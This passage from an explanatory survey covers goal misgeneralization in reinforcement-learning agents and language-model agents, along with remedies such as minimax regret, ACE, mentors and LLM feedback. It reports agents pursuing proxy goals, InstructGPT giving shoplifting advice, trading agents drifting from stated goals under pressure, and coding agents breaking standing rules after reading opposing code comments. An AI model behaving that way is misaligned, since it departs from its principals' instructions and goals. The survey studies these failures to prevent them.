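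The agent picked up some coins along the way, so its score alone could be misleading. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

The 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always in the same place. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A little variety wasn't enough in a second game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though it missed some reward by doing so.

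In a third game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test mazes reversed this ratio, making half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

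Training in the coin experiment also used a critic, a network that estimates the value of each situation, to guide the policy. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it in all 114 attempts that reached it. So the policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward. A robot that stored its critic's estimates instead of the reward would bring this kind of error into the next kitchen.

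### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found the same kind of fault in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that had received its task as an instruction with examples. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt included ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher asked the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns, but it asked "What's 6?" before evaluating 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

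Gopher could do the sum, and the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew every value. All ten examples fitted that instruction, but they also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering". An example with no unknowns would have fitted only the instruction.

Acting competently towards the wrong goal can be worse than acting at random. In another case, an agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost points for visiting them in the wrong one. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far below a random policy, even though it could observe throughout that it was losing points.

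Sometimes the only change from training is that the agent runs for longer. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

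One of their cases may not be goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to give informative answers because almost all its training questions were innocent. But its raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so the training objective itself may have favoured the advice.

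### Was the policy or the objective at fault?

One can tell these explanations apart by scoring the agent's behaviour under its training objective. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward, whereas an agent with a faulty reward scores highly while doing something nobody wanted.

The two sink programs from the previous section show how this works. `by_name` looks up the sink, and `by_place` uses the sink's old coordinates, where there is now a hob. Suppose the robot puts the cup on the hob. The best possible score is 0 in every case.

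| Stored program | Detector | Score the robot records | Score with correct labels | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `by_name` | Finds the sink | −3 | −3 | Policy |
| `by_name` | Labels the hob as the sink | 0 | −3 | Grounding |
| `by_place` | Not needed for the sink | 0 | 0 | Objective |

A person has to notice the problems in the last two rows, because the robot records a perfect score in both. The problem in the first row could trigger an alarm automatically if the robot has an expected score to compare against.

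A low score doesn't prove that the policy has another goal, since the policy may just be incompetent, like the trial-and-error learners in the houses from Fu and colleagues' study. To show misgeneralization, one would move the sink several times and check whether the policy keeps putting the cup on the hob.

A second check is to optimise a new policy for the stored objective. If the new policy takes the cup to the sink, the old policy was at fault. If it takes the cup to the hob again, the fault is in the objective or the grounding. A robot may have both faults, in which case the second will appear only after someone fixes the first.

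The main advantage of storing an explicit objective is that a planner that works out its actions from the reward in the new kitchen has no old habits to repeat. However, the planner also acts on any error in the objective or the detector, as happened when reward misidentification produced the spinning arm. A robot that re-optimises by practising in one fixed layout is also less protected, because its new policy may pick up a new habit there.

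Shah and colleagues draw the line differently, applying the term "goal misgeneralization" to any learning system, including one that infers feature weights. In their example, Alice's assistant sees her choose a nonstop night flight twice. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2, which explain both choices perfectly, and then books an expensive night flight that is the worst on offer. By the test above, the objective is at fault, because the booking gets the highest possible score under the learned weights. The distinction matters for the repair, since planning again with those weights would lead to the same booking.

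### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The definition allows for an agent learning the wrong goal but doesn't specify which goal it will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

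The agents' choices were consistent enough that giving each object a single score per agent predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of pairs left out of the calculation. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so which feature matters more probably depends on the particular shapes and colours. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. When both stages shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new object's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up pursuing.

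A household robot's earlier errands could likewise influence which feature of a new errand it learns, even if the new reward is correct. But the experiment covers only simple objects in mazes, and every agent used the same type of network.

### Training against the worst case

One remedy is to include training environments in which the intended goal and other goals require different actions, but these environments are hard to find. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. In a house where the cheese is never in the corner, the mouse could score 0.

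*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training has this weakness in general. The proposed remedy adds an adversary that picks the training mazes where the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of optimal, is largest. Against the mouse above, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is up to 1 point instead of 0.01. The paper also proves that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average regret is at most ε under any mixture of the same mazes.

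The experiments used three grid games and varied the share of informative mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on random mazes needed a share of about 10% in two of the games, one of them a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in the third, so the 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't carry over to every task. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the adversary succeeded with a 1% share. The strongest version, which edits mazes and computes the best possible score exactly, was robust at every share above zero.

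Computing that score exactly requires solving each maze, which is rarely possible outside small games. A more realistic adversary estimates it from the agent's best past attempt. In keys and chests, the maze-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate, because the agent rarely happened to get a high score in the informative mazes. When no informative maze existed at the start, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create one.

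The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. An inferred objective is least reliable in such rare environments. With `by_place` as the reward, the adversary would look for kitchens where the robot fails to put the cup at the old coordinates, and train the robot there until it succeeded.

### Keeping several possible rewards

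Armstrong and colleagues instead looked for rewards that agree in training and differ in the new environment. Their method, ACE, had four steps in CoinRun:

1. Train on levels with the coin at the end, and record which situations earn a reward.
2. Collect images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards.
3. Use both sets of images to produce two candidate rewards. One turned out to correspond to reaching the end of the level, and the other to getting the coin.
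4. Maximise the average of the two, or show a person a typical high-scoring image for each and ask which is right.

The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and the agent that maximised the average got it in 65.42%. After one answer from a person and 100,000 training steps on the chosen reward, the second agent got it in 71.70%. In one level, it turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind, which is better evidence of a changed goal than these percentages.

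The comparison is not entirely fair, because the standard agent wasn't trained on levels with moved coins. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others can't check how it finds its candidates. It will fail if neither candidate is right, and averaging doesn't help when the two can't both be satisfied. An agent can often collect the coin on its way to the end of the level, but a robot can't leave one cup both in the sink and under the window, so it would have to ask where the cup should go.

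### Asking for help

An agent can ask for help only if it detects that something is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent trained on levels with the coin at the end. When it asked for help, a second agent, trained with the coin placed randomly, chose the next action. They tried several triggers for asking, including uncertainty about which action to take and a detector for unusual images.

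Help always improved the results. But with the triggers based on uncertainty, the agent usually ran past the coin and asked for help only when it reached the far wall and found no coin there. Asking at random moments worked better than these triggers and about as well as the detector for unusual images, probably because some random requests came early.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers in the test levels to find out what was possible. One received the raw image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the image and asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The first agent's internal state apparently contained no information about the coin, which the agent had never needed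 to earn a reward. Similarly, a robot that has learned to go to the window may have no internal record of the sink that could prompt it to ask a question.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model may detect an ambiguity that the agent can't. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a maze agent's training two-thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 examples of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere and had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used its reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes.

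With the improved reward, the agent found the cheese in new places more often for seven of the ten training region sizes tested, and about as often for the other three. It did no better when the cheese was always in the same spot during training. Those mazes gave the agent no way to tell the cheese from the corner, so it learned the same policy despite the improved reward.

GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it was right 77% of the time about whether a path reached the cheese. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so its feedback was informative but noisy. Newer models would probably judge better. Running the agent in altered mazes is the harder requirement. Someone who can do that and knows the true reward there could just train the agent in those mazes.

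### Language-model agents that change goals

A language-model agent receives its goal in words and acts on it without a new policy being trained. We rarely know exactly which objective its developers trained it on, so experiments measure how well it keeps to the stated goal as its surroundings change.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to keys and chests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to reach a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the key distracted the model but did not replace its goal.

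Larger changes can happen over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents trade simulated stocks towards a stated goal while receiving messages in favour of a competing one. All the agents drifted to some extent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, all from 2025 or earlier. They measured drift from 0 to 1, in effect as the share of money in stocks that work against the stated goal. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions instead of maximising profit.

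The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps, with the same instructions still in place. Several models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In another test, the researchers changed the instructions from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low after the model itself had traded for 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched to the new goal.

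By the scoring test, these look like policy faults, because the agents did badly on the goal they had been given and well on another. But unclear instructions caused part of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told in the prompt that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to be used for the goal.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) varied which value the instructions favoured. Coding agents completed 12 requests under a standing rule, such as using cached logins for speed, while the code contained comments opposing it. GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule increasingly often, and did so in every run by the ninth request. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which put security ahead of speed. The pattern varied between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from a privacy rule instead.

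Some of these violations may come from reasonable readings of the instructions. According to one comment, auditors had found a critical privacy problem and the company now prohibited what the rule required. An agent that treats instructions as evidence of what the company wants should give such a comment some weight. Whether the agent should obey it depends on who could have written it, which the agent had no way to check.
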